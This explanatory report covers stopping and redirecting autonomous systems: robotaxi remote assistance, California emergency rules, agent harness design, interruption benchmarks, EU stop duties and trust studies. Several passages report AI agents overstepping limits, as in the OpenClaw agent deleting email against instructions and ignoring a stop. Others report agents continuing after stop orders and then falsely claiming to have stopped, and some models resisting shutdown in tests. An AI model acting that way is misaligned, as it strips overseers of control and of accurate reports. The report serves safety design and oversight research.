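A remote helper's prompt answer can also send a car into danger. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came upon a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, signals that require traffic to stop under Texas law. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents.

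A driverless taxi was the first vehicle travelling in its direction to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote helper in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The findings were still preliminary in September 2026.

Markey's office asked whether the helper had a US driving licence and whether a slow link had delivered an outdated picture. Given the helper's location, Waymo's use of overseas staff is unlikely to explain the mistake. A slow link is also an unlikely cause, because the car had already stopped for the bus when it sent its request, and the bus's stop arms were still out when the car drove off. The helper may have misread the video or hurried, but the published findings do not give the cause.

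All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. This safeguard works well against an unsafe path but poorly against a wrong fact. A car that detects a cyclist in a proposed path has its own evidence for rejecting it. In the Austin case, the car requested help because it was unsure about the bus, so it had little basis for overruling the helper.

A mistaken "no" put children at risk, whereas a mistaken "yes" would only have delayed the car briefly. Designers could therefore let a car leave a stop that the law may require only if a second helper confirms the "no". If each helper wrongly answers "no" once in 500 times and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only once in 250,000. But two people watching the same unclear video may make the same mistake, so the benefit would be smaller. The second check would also add work to the queue, which is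 a reason to reserve it for a few dangerous questions.

Helpers are only part of the school-bus problem, since a car can pass a bus without requesting help. NHTSA opened a federal investigation after a car passed a bus in Atlanta in September 2025 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update that December, but the Austin case happened a month later. Federal investigators are also looking into another passing in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

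### Passengers, police and firefighters

A passenger may have the most urgent reason to redirect a taxi. California treats passengers as choosing a destination but not monitoring or operating the car. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a way for passengers and remote staff to talk to each other if something goes wrong. Tesla's passengers can call an operator for help.

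Designers must decide what "stop" means for a passenger's stop button, as they must for a stop order to a drone. Braking at once would be dangerous on a motorway, so "stop" usually has to mean "pull over at the next safe place". The car should also respond to the button without going through a remote helper. Otherwise, a passenger who felt ill during a power cut would have to wait in the same queue as cars needing help at unlit traffic lights.

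Police officers and firefighters need to move a car that is in their way, and there is usually no passenger to ask. San Francisco's firefighters can telephone Waymo and ask a helper to move it. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief, told the March hearing that they could not always get through, and that helpers sometimes could not move the car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that, the day before that hearing, a Waymo car had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and a police officer got in and drove the car away. An officer could not do this in a robotaxi without a steering wheel.

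Remote help works better when the helper already knows about the emergency. The NTSB found that after a Waymo car struck a student on foot in Santa Monica, California, a helper called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The student reported minor injuries.

### California's rules

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, partly to carry out a 2024 state law, AB 1777. The requirements below apply to driverless vehicles weighing less than 10,001 pounds, which include taxis but not heavy lorries. Since 1 July, companies have had to certify that they meet them.

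| Who needs something | What the company must provide | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency official on the telephone | An answer from remote staff who know the car's situation | 30 seconds |
| An official beside the car | A voice link to the same kind of staff | 30 seconds |
| An official who needs the car moved | Staff who can immobilise it, let the official move it, or make it move as directed | None stated |
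| An official clearing an emergency area | An order to the fleet to leave or avoid the area | 2 minutes |
| An official who wants to start sending such messages | The information needed to set this up | 30 business days |

If a car has an override system, police and firefighters must be able to use it to immobilise or move the car, and the company must train them.

To clear an area, an official sends an "emergency geofencing message". The message can identify the area by address, junction, coordinates or any other reasonable description. This makes it easy for a busy dispatcher to send, but the company then has to turn "the corner of Fifth and Mission" into a boundary its cars can follow. The official sets how long the order lasts and can extend it.

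The two-minute limit applies to sending the order, not to clearing the area. After complaints that an earlier draft of the rules went further than state law, the department changed its definition to say that a company must "issue direction to its fleet", according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Cars already inside must still leave, and the company may lose its permit if its cars do not comply, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

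Suppose the closed area is 600 metres across and a taxi is in the middle. At 5 metres per second on an empty street, the taxi needs a minute to drive out (300 ÷ 5), so it could still be there three minutes after the official's message. A fire engine at 15 metres per second would arrive from a station a kilometre away in 67 seconds. Dispatchers should therefore send the message when they send the engine, rather than wait for the crew to find a taxi in the way.

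The 30-second limit would have greatly helped the dispatcher who waited 53 minutes, but it guarantees only that someone answers. That person may still be unable to move the car, and the rules set no deadline for getting it out of the way. Companies must report cars that become immobilised, and those reports should show whether answering faster helps get cars off the road.

Police can also issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), says this power also began on 1 July and that companies have 72 hours to respond. The notice comes too late to redirect the car, but the department can use its new powers to limit a company's fleet size, operating area or speed if problems continue.

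## Redirecting and stopping AI software agents

California's rules let emergency officials order a robotaxi out of an area without going through its passengers. The operator of an AI software agent, usually the person who gave it the task, often has only a chat window, and orders typed there go to the same AI model that is doing the work. The connection between the operator and the model is fast and seldom fails. Problems tend to arise after an order arrives, in the software that controls when the model reads it and whether work already under way stops.

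### The loop of model and tools

A large language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent that can delete files or book flights, developers surround it with ordinary software, the harness, which runs a loop:

1. The harness sends the model the task, the conversation so far and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands.
2. The model replies with a request to use one or more of the tools.
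3. The harness checks the request against its rules, asks the operator for approval if the rules require it, and runs the tool.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and starts again.

The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps or spending. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 decisions that harness builders have to make, drawn from building one harness and testing ten others by hand. Joshi treats the model's reply as a request that the harness can always refuse.

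The model receives input only from the harness, at the start of each pass. An order typed while a tool is running must either wait for the next pass or interrupt the current one. A Mars rover is in a similar position between contacts with Earth, but an agent's designer chooses when the contacts happen.

### Where a new message can enter

Suppose the survey drone has landed and an agent is deleting 2,000 blurred photographs from its survey, in ten batches of 200, at five photographs a second. Ten seconds into the first batch, when 50 are already gone, the operator learns that the rescue service wants every picture of the far bank, including blurred ones, and types "keep everything from the far bank". The number of photographs the agent deletes before the model reads this message depends on the point at which the harness inserts it.

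| Where the message enters | When the model reads it | Photographs deleted in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| In a queue until the whole task is over | After all ten batches | 1,950 |
| After the current step | 30 seconds later, when the batch ends | 150 |
| By cancelling the current step | About a second later | 5 |

A queue is the simplest option to build and works well for a follow-up task, but here it delivers the order after every photograph has passed the point of no return. Delivering the message after the current step lets the tool finish cleanly, but the order has to wait for the rest of that step. Designers can shorten the wait by making the steps smaller. With batches of 20, the agent would delete at most 20 more photographs before the model received the order. But if each request to the model takes 10 seconds, the whole job would grow from 500 seconds (10 steps of 50 seconds) to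 1,400 (100 steps of 14 seconds).

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AgentScope 1.0*, describe a framework for building agents, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, that cancels the current step. The operator's order would pass through it like this:

1. An interruption signal arrives, and the framework cancels the loop wherever it has got to, whether the model is composing a reply or a tool is running.
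2. The framework keeps the unfinished output, such as a log of the first 50 deletions, and adds a note that the user interrupted it.
3. A routine written by the developer takes over. It can return a stock reply or send the model a fresh request.
4. The model reads the partial log, the note and the new order together, then resumes, revises or abandons its plan.

Without the note, the model could mistake a log of 50 deletions for the result of a finished batch and start the next batch. This kind of cancellation stops the framework from waiting for the tool, but a tool on another company's server may keep running.

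Whichever route a harness uses, it has to deliver each message exactly once. Joshi notes that this can go wrong when a message arrives just as the agent is finishing, or when two parts of the software each keep a queue and both deliver the same order. Repeating "keep the far bank" does no harm, but an agent that receives "delete the next ten" twice will delete 20. MAVLink's limit on duplicate commands gives drones similar protection. In Joshi's tests, messages sent during a task each arrived once and survived a restart of the program.

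### Changing the task midway: InterruptBench

A message that reaches the model may still not change what the agent does. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, measured this with a test called InterruptBench. It uses 165 web tasks on a forum, a code-sharing site, a map, an online shop and a system for managing a shop's content. For each task, an AI model rewrote the original request as an opening request and a later message that completed or corrected it. The later message took one of three forms:

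- **Addition:** the user supplies a detail or requirement that was missing.
- **Revision:** the user corrects a mistake in the opening request.
- **Retraction:** the user withdraws a condition.

The researchers first ran the agent on the opening request alone and counted its actions. They then replayed that run, inserted the later message 60% of the way through, and let the agent continue. If the first run took 20 actions, the message came after the twelfth. An agent succeeded if its result matched what the user ultimately wanted. For comparison, the researchers applied the same standard to runs without the later message.

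The table gives final success rates for six models. The first two columns cover additions. The last column covers a separate test with three successive updates, which could mix additions, revisions and retractions.

| Model | Addition never sent | One addition | Three mixed updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% | 39% |
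| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% | 24% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% | 14% |

Most of the adaptation happened quickly. Within ten actions of an addition, Opus had succeeded at about 50% of the tasks, Sonnet at roughly 40% and Haiku at 33%. Opus gained only another five points by the thirtieth action. If an agent has shown no sign of changing course after ten actions, the operator should therefore probably step in again.

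The correction message mattered most for revisions, where Opus got 2% of tasks right without it and 54% with it. It mattered less for retractions, because agents often produced the right result while still following the condition that was no longer needed. In those tasks, the message mainly helped them finish sooner.

Zou and colleagues describe a failure in which the agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user added that the journey should start at Randyland, an attraction in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" box and reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changed the box and recalculated the routes before answering. The survey drone had the same problem when its operator changed the mission but left an old return route in its memory.

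Adapting to an addition hardly changed the average number of actions, but Opus produced 8% more text and Haiku 44% more. The agents wasted the most text in tasks they failed both with and without the message, because they often kept planning to no effect.

The tasks are hard, so an agent that fails after an interruption might also have failed if the user had given the full request at the start. Comparing interrupted runs with runs that never received the message shows how much the message helped, but doesn't measure the harm from its late arrival. Success rose with each extra update partly by design, since every update supplied something the agent needed. Zou and colleagues point to DeepSeek's slight decline between the second and third updates as a sign that later messages can interfere with earlier ones, but the decline is only one task out of 165, too small a difference to support that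 conclusion.

The test is also easier than many real redirections. The updates never made earlier work useless, and the agent received each one between actions, with no tool running and nothing irreversible about to happen. Of the seven steps of a redirection, InterruptBench tests whether the agent replans after it has received the order. All six models date from 2025 and their makers have since released stronger ones, so the percentages are out of date, but it is still worth testing whether newer agents leave old values in forms.

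### What a stop has to reach

A stop needs no interpretation, but it has to reach more of the system than a new instruction does. Joshi sets out what should happen after the operator presses Stop:

- The harness starts no new tool and sends the model no new request. It has to check before every tool, because with one check per step a tool can slip through.
- It ends the commands already running, along with any other programs they have started.
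- It withdraws every open request for approval. Otherwise, a late click on "Allow" could still set off the action.
- It stops any helper agents that the main agent has started.
- It leaves the model an accurate record. If the harness files a stopped action as one that the operator refused, the model may later avoid something it has permission to do.

Joshi's own harness, a desktop program called Crewroom, failed part of this. In all three trials, Joshi pressed the interrupt keys during a 30-second command, and the harness immediately reported that the command had been "aborted before completion". The command still ran to the end and did what it was meant to do, and the harness then closed with the code that signals success. In a related test, the harness reported that a command with a three-second limit had timed out, but the command ran to completion and held up the agent for 45 seconds.

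A fault like this can arise when the harness stops waiting for a command to finish but doesn't end the command. In the photograph example, the operator would see "aborted" after 50 deletions while the program went on to delete the other 150 in the batch. A false confirmation is worse than none because the operator will probably turn to something else, whereas a missing confirmation gives them a reason to check the folder or switch off the computer.

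Joshi found the fault in a mode that runs one task and exits, and no one else checked the results. Other harnesses may behave better, and Joshi did not record which versions of them the tests covered. But the fault appeared every time, and developers have little reason to invent faults in their own software.

Rarer faults are harder to catch. One of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi found no cause. The Fire Scout's software apparently failed in a similar way, when a command arrived at the wrong moment. Joshi recommends testing a stop at every stage of the agent's work, and running the test 30 times at the stages most prone to timing faults. A fault that appears in one run out of ten has only a 4% chance of not appearing in 30 runs (0.9 to the 30th power), but a fault that appears in one run out of 100 has a 74% chance. Harness builders can run thousands of such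 tests automatically.

### The agent that went on deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email account. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Yue told the agent to suggest messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had followed the same routine on a test inbox for weeks, but in her real inbox, which was much larger, it began deleting messages.

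Yue used her phone to tell the agent to stop, but it continued. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it remembered the instruction and had violated it.

The agent probably lost Yue's instruction when its harness summarized the conversation. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. The test inbox may have been too small to trigger this, in which case more weeks of testing on it would not have revealed the problem. The agent's apology is weak evidence about the cause, because Yue's question had just reminded it of the instruction.

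Joshi recommends that a harness copy standing rules from their original source after every summary, and keep the operator's typed messages word for word as far as space allows. That would make an instruction like Yue's more likely to survive, but the model would still have to follow it. Read-only access would have protected the mailbox more reliably, because the agent could still have suggested deletions but the mail system would have rejected any it attempted, whatever the summary left out.

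Another problem in the incident was that Yue could give the agent orders by phone but could stop it only at the computer. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of the ways people lose control of agents, identifies a pattern across the incidents it collects in which people directed agents through one interface but had to halt them through another, by physical or administrative means. Any screen that can start an agent or send it orders should therefore also have a stop control that does not pass through the model.

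### Why the harness should carry out the stop

An operator who types "stop" into the chat is relying on the model to end its own work. The model may not process the message until the current tool has finished, and may then weigh it against other considerations. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) compares this method with a stop carried out by the harness, the software that runs the model.

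The experiment put a halt marker in a tool's output while the agent was working. In one set of trials, the agent had to read the marker and stop itself. In the other, the harness scanned each tool's output and ended the loop as soon as the marker appeared. Across six models with 20 trials each, the agents stopped themselves in 28 of 120 trials, or 23%. A Gemini model stopped in all 20 of its trials, and the other five models stopped in 8 of 100. The harness stopped the agent in all 120 trials, with no further tool use, and never stopped one by mistake in 60 trials without a marker.

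The harness always ends the loop once it detects the marker, so its perfect score in the 120 trials mainly confirmed that the software worked. The models scored low, but some may have had good reason to ignore the marker, which arrived in a tool's output, where attackers also hide instructions. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for adding shutdown requests to existing agent tests, deals with this ambiguity by giving the agent a way to verify a request. Some models have nonetheless resisted shutdown in tests.

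This ambiguity is a reason to take the decision away from the model. If the model obeys every message that looks like a stop order, anyone who can put text on a web page can halt the agent, but if it screens those messages, it will sometimes ignore its own operator. A stop button connected to the harness avoids this trade-off because it sends the order through a channel that web pages cannot write to.

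A model's statement that it has stopped also needs to be checked. Legouge (2026), in *Vous dites « stop », l'agent IA continue puis affirme s'être arrêté*, reported in December on research in which some agents continued after a stop order and then claimed to have stopped. Technical restrictions worked where instructions had not. The harness's record of which tools ran, and when, is better evidence than anything the agent writes, unless the harness makes the mistake Joshi found.

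A firmer instruction to the model may not solve the problem, as a small example from Joshi shows. One model kept writing its closing message twice. Telling it not to repeat itself made no difference over ten runs, and neither did combining that instruction with a change to the text that the tool returned. A rule in the display software then removed the duplicates. Instructions may likewise fail to limit what an agent does. SmarterArticles reports that agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs by researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities.

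The harness can stop or pause the agent and enforce limits such as "delete nothing" or "spend no more than £50", but working out which photographs show the far bank needs the model. For a new goal or method, the safest sequence is for the harness to pause the agent before passing on the instruction, so that nothing else happens while the model processes it. In the photograph example, the pause would save the pictures even if the model then identified the wrong bank.

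Letting the model wrap up its own work can also help. A harness that ends everything at once may leave a folder half sorted or a website half updated, and the model is often best able to clean up. Designers can still block all changes immediately, then let the model inspect the situation with read-only tools and propose repairs for the operator to approve.

A company running many agents needs a way to stop all of them. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September 2026. In November 2026, it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An agent that takes one action every five seconds could take seven more in that time, and 1,000 copies could take 7,000. Noticing the problem and deciding to act take additional time before the order is given.

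### What a stop cannot undo

The harness in the halt-marker experiment works only on agents inside the loop it controls, so it does not affect an agent that has started a program elsewhere. Even a perfect stop does not undo earlier actions, such as a delivered email or a cleared payment.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* treats control as one ability at three moments: setting bounds before an action, stopping it while it happens, and reversing it afterwards. Its questions for designers include how long the user has before an action takes effect and whether anyone can undo it. For a drone, speed and distance largely fix the point of no return. For a software agent, a designer can often move it:

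| Action | Point of no return in a simple design | How to move it later |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file | When the command runs | Put the file in a bin for 30 days |
| Sending an email | When the agent sends it | Hold it in the outbox for a minute |
| Editing a website | When the page changes | Prepare a draft and publish it in one step |
| Paying a bill | When the bank accepts the payment | Schedule it for the next morning |

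The delay before a message is sent has to be longer than the operator needs to notice a problem and stop the agent. Suppose the operator takes 20 seconds to notice an unwanted email and 5 more to press Stop. A 30-second delay would leave enough time to stop the email, but a 10-second delay would not. Neither would help if the operator were at lunch, so an agent that works unattended needs longer delays or tighter permissions.

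A harness can also keep an action reversible by requiring approval first, but Joshi notes that too many prompts about harmless commands train people to click yes. It makes sense to save these prompts for irreversible actions and let the agent do the rest without approval.

Stopping an agent can also leave it unclear whether its last action took effect. If the harness cuts off a payment while the bank is processing it, the money may already have moved, and an agent that tries again could pay twice. After a crash, Joshi's harness marks such actions as having an unknown outcome and instructs the model to check before repeating them. A harness should do the same after a deliberate stop.

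They also need to make sure that a stopped agent stays stopped. A harness built to recover from crashes keeps a record of unfinished work. If a deliberate stop leaves that record in place, the agent may resume the work when the computer restarts. Scheduled jobs can also start the agent again the next morning. The stop has to cancel both the unfinished work and the scheduled jobs, and the screen should list anything it could not cancel.

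### Legal duties to make AI systems stoppable

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and parts of policing. The requirement would normally cover an agent that screens job applications, but not one that tidies its owner's inbox.

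Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

The Act leaves designers to decide what a "safe state" is for software, much as the designers of a fixed-wing drone must decide what "stop" means in the air. Software that halts halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave some records in neither. A safe stop might mean finishing the current record or returning to the last complete copy.

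*The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that the law needs to settle whether a system can be halted, by whom and with what consequences. It tests this view against six scenarios, and in several of them a working stop button would not be enough.

Sometimes the person best placed to stop an agent lacks permission to do so. Anyone near an escalator can press its stop button, but a colleague who sees an agent deleting the wrong files may have no account on the system. In other cases, there is less evidence to justify a stop when the stakes are higher, and the system may resist being interrupted. A rule that allows a stop only after proof of harm would be least useful in the most dangerous of these cases.

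A third scenario is slow drift, in which no single step is bad enough to justify a stop and the problem appears only in the total. A person approving one deletion at a time could miss this. Software can catch some of it by counting actions, for example by pausing the agent after every 500 deletions until someone has looked at the overall result. A person who knows what a normal total looks like has to set the limit.

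Aviation rules require a pilot on an unstable approach to break off the landing and go round again, but some continue. The operator of an agent that has nearly finished a long task may be just as reluctant to interrupt it. Requiring a stop button does not address this reluctance, which the AI Act tries to handle separately by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

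Letting more people stop an agent adds risk, because a mistaken or malicious stop can also do damage. Halting an agent that sorts photographs might waste an hour, but halting one that schedules ambulances could endanger patients. A reasonable rule would let almost anyone pause an agent whose work can wait, but require the operator's permission to restart it or give it a new task. If the work cannot wait, the organisation needs a person or a simpler system ready to take over before it lets anyone stop the agent.

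## What happens to trust when operators gain or lose control

A stop button can make an AI agent safer, and it may also affect how willing people are to use the agent. The Defense Science Board suggested this when it called poor directability a barrier to trust. If the board was right, operators should trust a machine more when they gain the power to redirect it and less when they lose that power.

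Researchers have tested parts of this claim, but "control" meant something different in almost every experiment. Some let people correct a machine's answers, others varied how much of the steering people did, and very few took control away partway through. Several also recorded only how often people used the machine, which measures reliance rather than trust.

### Forecasts that people could adjust

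The best-known evidence in favour comes from forecasting. Earlier work had shown that people tend to reject an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if they have also seen it outperform a human forecaster. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could correct it.

Researchers asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict how 20 real school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants were told that a statistical model could also make the predictions, and that it missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Accurate predictions earned a bonus of up to $5. One group saw the model's predictions and could use them however they liked. The others had to choose between the model and their own judgement before they started, and the researchers varied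 what people who chose the model could do with its predictions. An online experiment with 816 people then varied how much they could adjust the model's predictions.

| What people could do with the model's predictions | Chose the model, laboratory | Chose the model, online |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Replace 10 of the 20 | 73% | Not tested |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
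| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | Not tested | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | Not tested | 68% |

Letting people make small changes to a model's predictions raised use of the model by more than 20 percentage points, and cutting the largest allowed change from 10 percentiles to 2 had no detectable effect. People seem to have wanted some say in the result more than the power to fix it. A change of 2 percentiles can do little for a model that misses by 17.5, and people with that limit did not use all of it, moving the predictions by 1.33 percentiles on average.

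In a further experiment, researchers assigned 818 people to make ten predictions with the model, either using it unchanged, adjusting its output by up to 10 percentiles, or adjusting its output freely. Those who could adjust its output were clearly more satisfied with the method, but they were not significantly more confident that it had performed well. After learning their scores, everyone chose a method for ten more predictions. Of those who had been able to adjust the model's output, 30% chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to.

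So people who had some control were more willing to give it up. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a simpler explanation. Those who had to use the model unchanged made no predictions of their own in the first round, so they never saw how inaccurate their judgement was.

More control did not produce better forecasts. In the second round, people who adjusted the model freely missed by 20.25 percentiles on average, against 17.90 for those with a 10-percentile limit and 18.20 for those who left the model alone. People had chosen their own methods for that round, which could explain some of the gap. But unlimited adjustment also did worse than the unchanged model in the first round, when the researchers assigned the methods.

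Adjusting a forecast is like editing a play before launching it. Participants had plenty of time, a mistake cost them at most a few dollars, and nobody took away control they already had. They showed the same preference with human advice. In another of the team's experiments, the option to adjust raised the share who would use a stranger's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and an algorithm's from 46% to 69%. The experiments are good evidence that a little control increases reliance on an imperfect adviser, but much weaker evidence about an operator whose command link fails mid-flight.

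### Fighter pilots and a direct test of directability

Researchers interviewed 166 US Air Force fighter pilots, 131 of whom flew F-16s and 35 F-22s, about two systems not yet in service. One would automatically take control for a short time to avoid a collision with another aircraft. The other was an autonomous wingman, a drone that would fly itself and take high-level orders from the lead pilot. The pilots read a description of each system and named the biggest barrier to trusting it.

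Many pilots worried that the collision system would interfere when they needed to fly close to another aircraft to inspect battle damage or practise dogfighting. Some feared that it would avoid one aircraft in a tight formation by steering into another. These answers support the claim that people distrust a machine that can overrule them, although many pilots also doubted that the system's sensors and data links would be reliable enough.

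Pilots' main concern about the wingman was the extra work of directing it when they were already busy, followed by its reliability and the lack of a human decision-maker on board. So being able to redirect a machine can put people off if doing so takes too much attention. The interviews can't show how much these concerns would affect trust in practice, because the pilots were imagining systems they had not flown with and the researchers had asked specifically about barriers.

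In *Directability's influence on human-agent trust*, a bachelor's project at Delft University of Technology, Jiang, Verhagen and colleagues tested the claim more directly. Twelve people each played four rounds of a computer game, fetching coloured blocks from nine rooms with a software agent. Tigers in some rooms could hurt the player but not the agent. In one round, players could not message the agent. In the others, they could send commands to enter a room, which the agent always obeyed; suggestions, which it sometimes followed; or warnings to stay out of a room, which it occasionally ignored.

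After each round, players rated their trust on a five-point scale. The researchers also counted how often players entered a tiger's room, assuming that a player who trusted the agent would leave the dangerous rooms to it.

| Messages allowed | Average trust score | Average visits to a tiger's room |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Warnings | 2.69 | 1.00 |
| Suggestions | 2.94 | 0.67 |
| Commands | 3.10 | 0.75 |

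Players trusted the agent significantly more when they could send it commands or suggestions than when they could send no messages. The number of times players entered tiger rooms did not differ significantly between conditions, and it is a doubtful measure of trust. Players who could not send messages had no way to direct the agent to a tiger's room, so going in themselves may have been the quickest way to finish.

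Players' trust scores were also 1.09 points higher in rounds they won than in rounds they lost. That difference is almost as large as the 1.15-point gap between commands and no messages. If commands helped players win, the players may have been responding to the win as much as to the control. Separating the two effects would require an agent that performs equally well whether or not the player can direct it.

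### More trust with less control

Several other experiments point the opposite way. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust in Teleoperated Trajectory*, had 24 people guide a robotic arm in the next room along a curved line on a screen. The software blended the person's movements with the robot's own:

position sent to the arm = γ × robot's position + (1 − γ) × person's position

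The robot's share of control, γ (gamma), ranges from 0 to 1. If the robot's command is on the line and the person's is 5 centimetres off, the combined command sent to the arm is 4 centimetres off when γ is 0.2 (0.8 × 5) and 1 centimetre off when γ is 0.8 (0.2 × 5).

The researchers compared those two settings and measured trust with a questionnaire about the robot's reliability and capability, and with a single question, "How much do you trust the robot?" People trusted the robot more on both measures when they had less control. They also followed the line more accurately, with an average error of 0.83 centimetres instead of 2.16.

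Pan and colleagues point out that better performance may explain the result. The robot knew the correct path and followed it almost perfectly, so every reduction in the person's share of control improved the outcome. People who made larger errors also reported less trust (a correlation of −0.56), but this figure combines both settings, so it may partly reflect the change in control. The line never moved and the robot never made a serious mistake, so people had no need to redirect it and no reason to want more control.

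People may also have trusted the robot because it made the job feel easier. They reported a lower workload when it did more of the steering, but neither their pupil size nor their accuracy at tapping a rhythm during the task clearly changed.

*Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (García Cárdenas, Kenan and colleagues, 2026) compared three levels of control over a longer distance. Twenty people in Bristol directed a robotic arm in Genoa to wipe a surface, as a robot might when checking a nuclear plant for contamination. They used a joystick, a touchscreen, and a one-click mode that started a recorded movement, which they then supervised. Workload scored 52 out of 100 with the joystick, 43 with the touchscreen and 31 with the one-click mode.

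Trust was an estimated 0.06 units higher with the joystick than with the touchscreen, and 0.04 units higher with one-click supervision than with the touchscreen. These estimates put the joystick slightly ahead, although the researchers describe one-click supervision as producing the most trust. The plausible range for one-click supervision's advantage over the touchscreen was −0.01 to 0.09, so there may have been no advantage.

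These figures also mean something different from Pan and colleagues' questionnaire scores. García Cárdenas and colleagues inferred trust with a statistical model that combined people's performance with skin conductance, blinking and facial temperature, so performance was part of the trust score. A cooler nose might indicate stress, but it doesn't show whether the person would rely on the robot again. The study is better evidence about workload, which people reported themselves, than about trust.

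*Challenges in Collaborative HRI for Remote Robot Teams* (2019) provides weak evidence that the order in which operators have more or less control affects their trust. People worked with a team of remote robots twice. One time they chose which robots to deploy and where, and the other time they only agreed to actions that a robot assistant proposed. Those who began with little control expected the assistant to make errors a median of 10% of the time, compared with 20% for those who began with more control.

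The researchers concluded that handing over control at first leads to higher trust. But the group that expected more errors also went from more control to less, so disappointment at losing control could have contributed. The researchers reported a significant difference on only one of the 14 questionnaire items, and with that many items, one may differ by chance.

### When the link fails partway

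*Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) describes the design of the closest experiment to a lost link, which took place at the University of Bristol. Participants searched an area for printed codes with two robots nearby. They could scan some codes alone, but for others they had to use a tablet to call a robot and wait ten seconds while it pointed its camera at a second code. Each successful joint scan earned five points. Researchers controlled the robots behind the scenes.

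Half the participants could call the robots throughout, while the other half lost communications from the third minute to the sixth. When they called a robot during the outage, the tablet displayed "Robot is unavailable", and the robots kept circling the area.

*Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2024) appears to report the results of the same experiment. Afterwards, people with a full link rated their trust at 81.1% on average, and people whose link had failed rated it at 60.5%. The second group's average had fallen 12.8 points from 73.3%, but the fall was not statistically significant. The analysis used 44 ratings, taken before and after, which implies only 22 people. With about 11 people in each group, it could miss a real fall of that size.

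Average trust rose among people whose link kept working. This suggests that losing the link prevented trust from growing, but it is unclear whether the loss reduced the trust people already had.

They also do not show that losing control caused the difference. For three minutes, participants also lost the robots' help and the chance to earn points with it. The message on the tablet made the robot sound at fault, although the radio had supposedly failed. People might have reacted differently to "Link lost: robots are continuing to search and will report in three minutes", particularly if the robots had then come back with useful results.

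### What people do as they gain experience

Most experiments last an hour or less, while operators may use a machine for months. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) covers 16 search-and-rescue missions based on DARPA's Subterranean Challenge. The operators said they had moved over time from managing the robots closely to trusting them to work alone. Watching the robots complete a course without help sped up this change, especially when the operators had just directed robots through a similar course.

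Two operators were ready to use their control less but still valued having it. One recalled an intervention that had done more harm than good. The other said, "I might rely on the autonomy a bit more", but still thought the robots were probably less efficient alone than when a person could intervene.

A much larger set of records shows people making a similar change with an AI agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action unless the user turned on automatic approval. Users could also interrupt it while it worked.

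People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds long.

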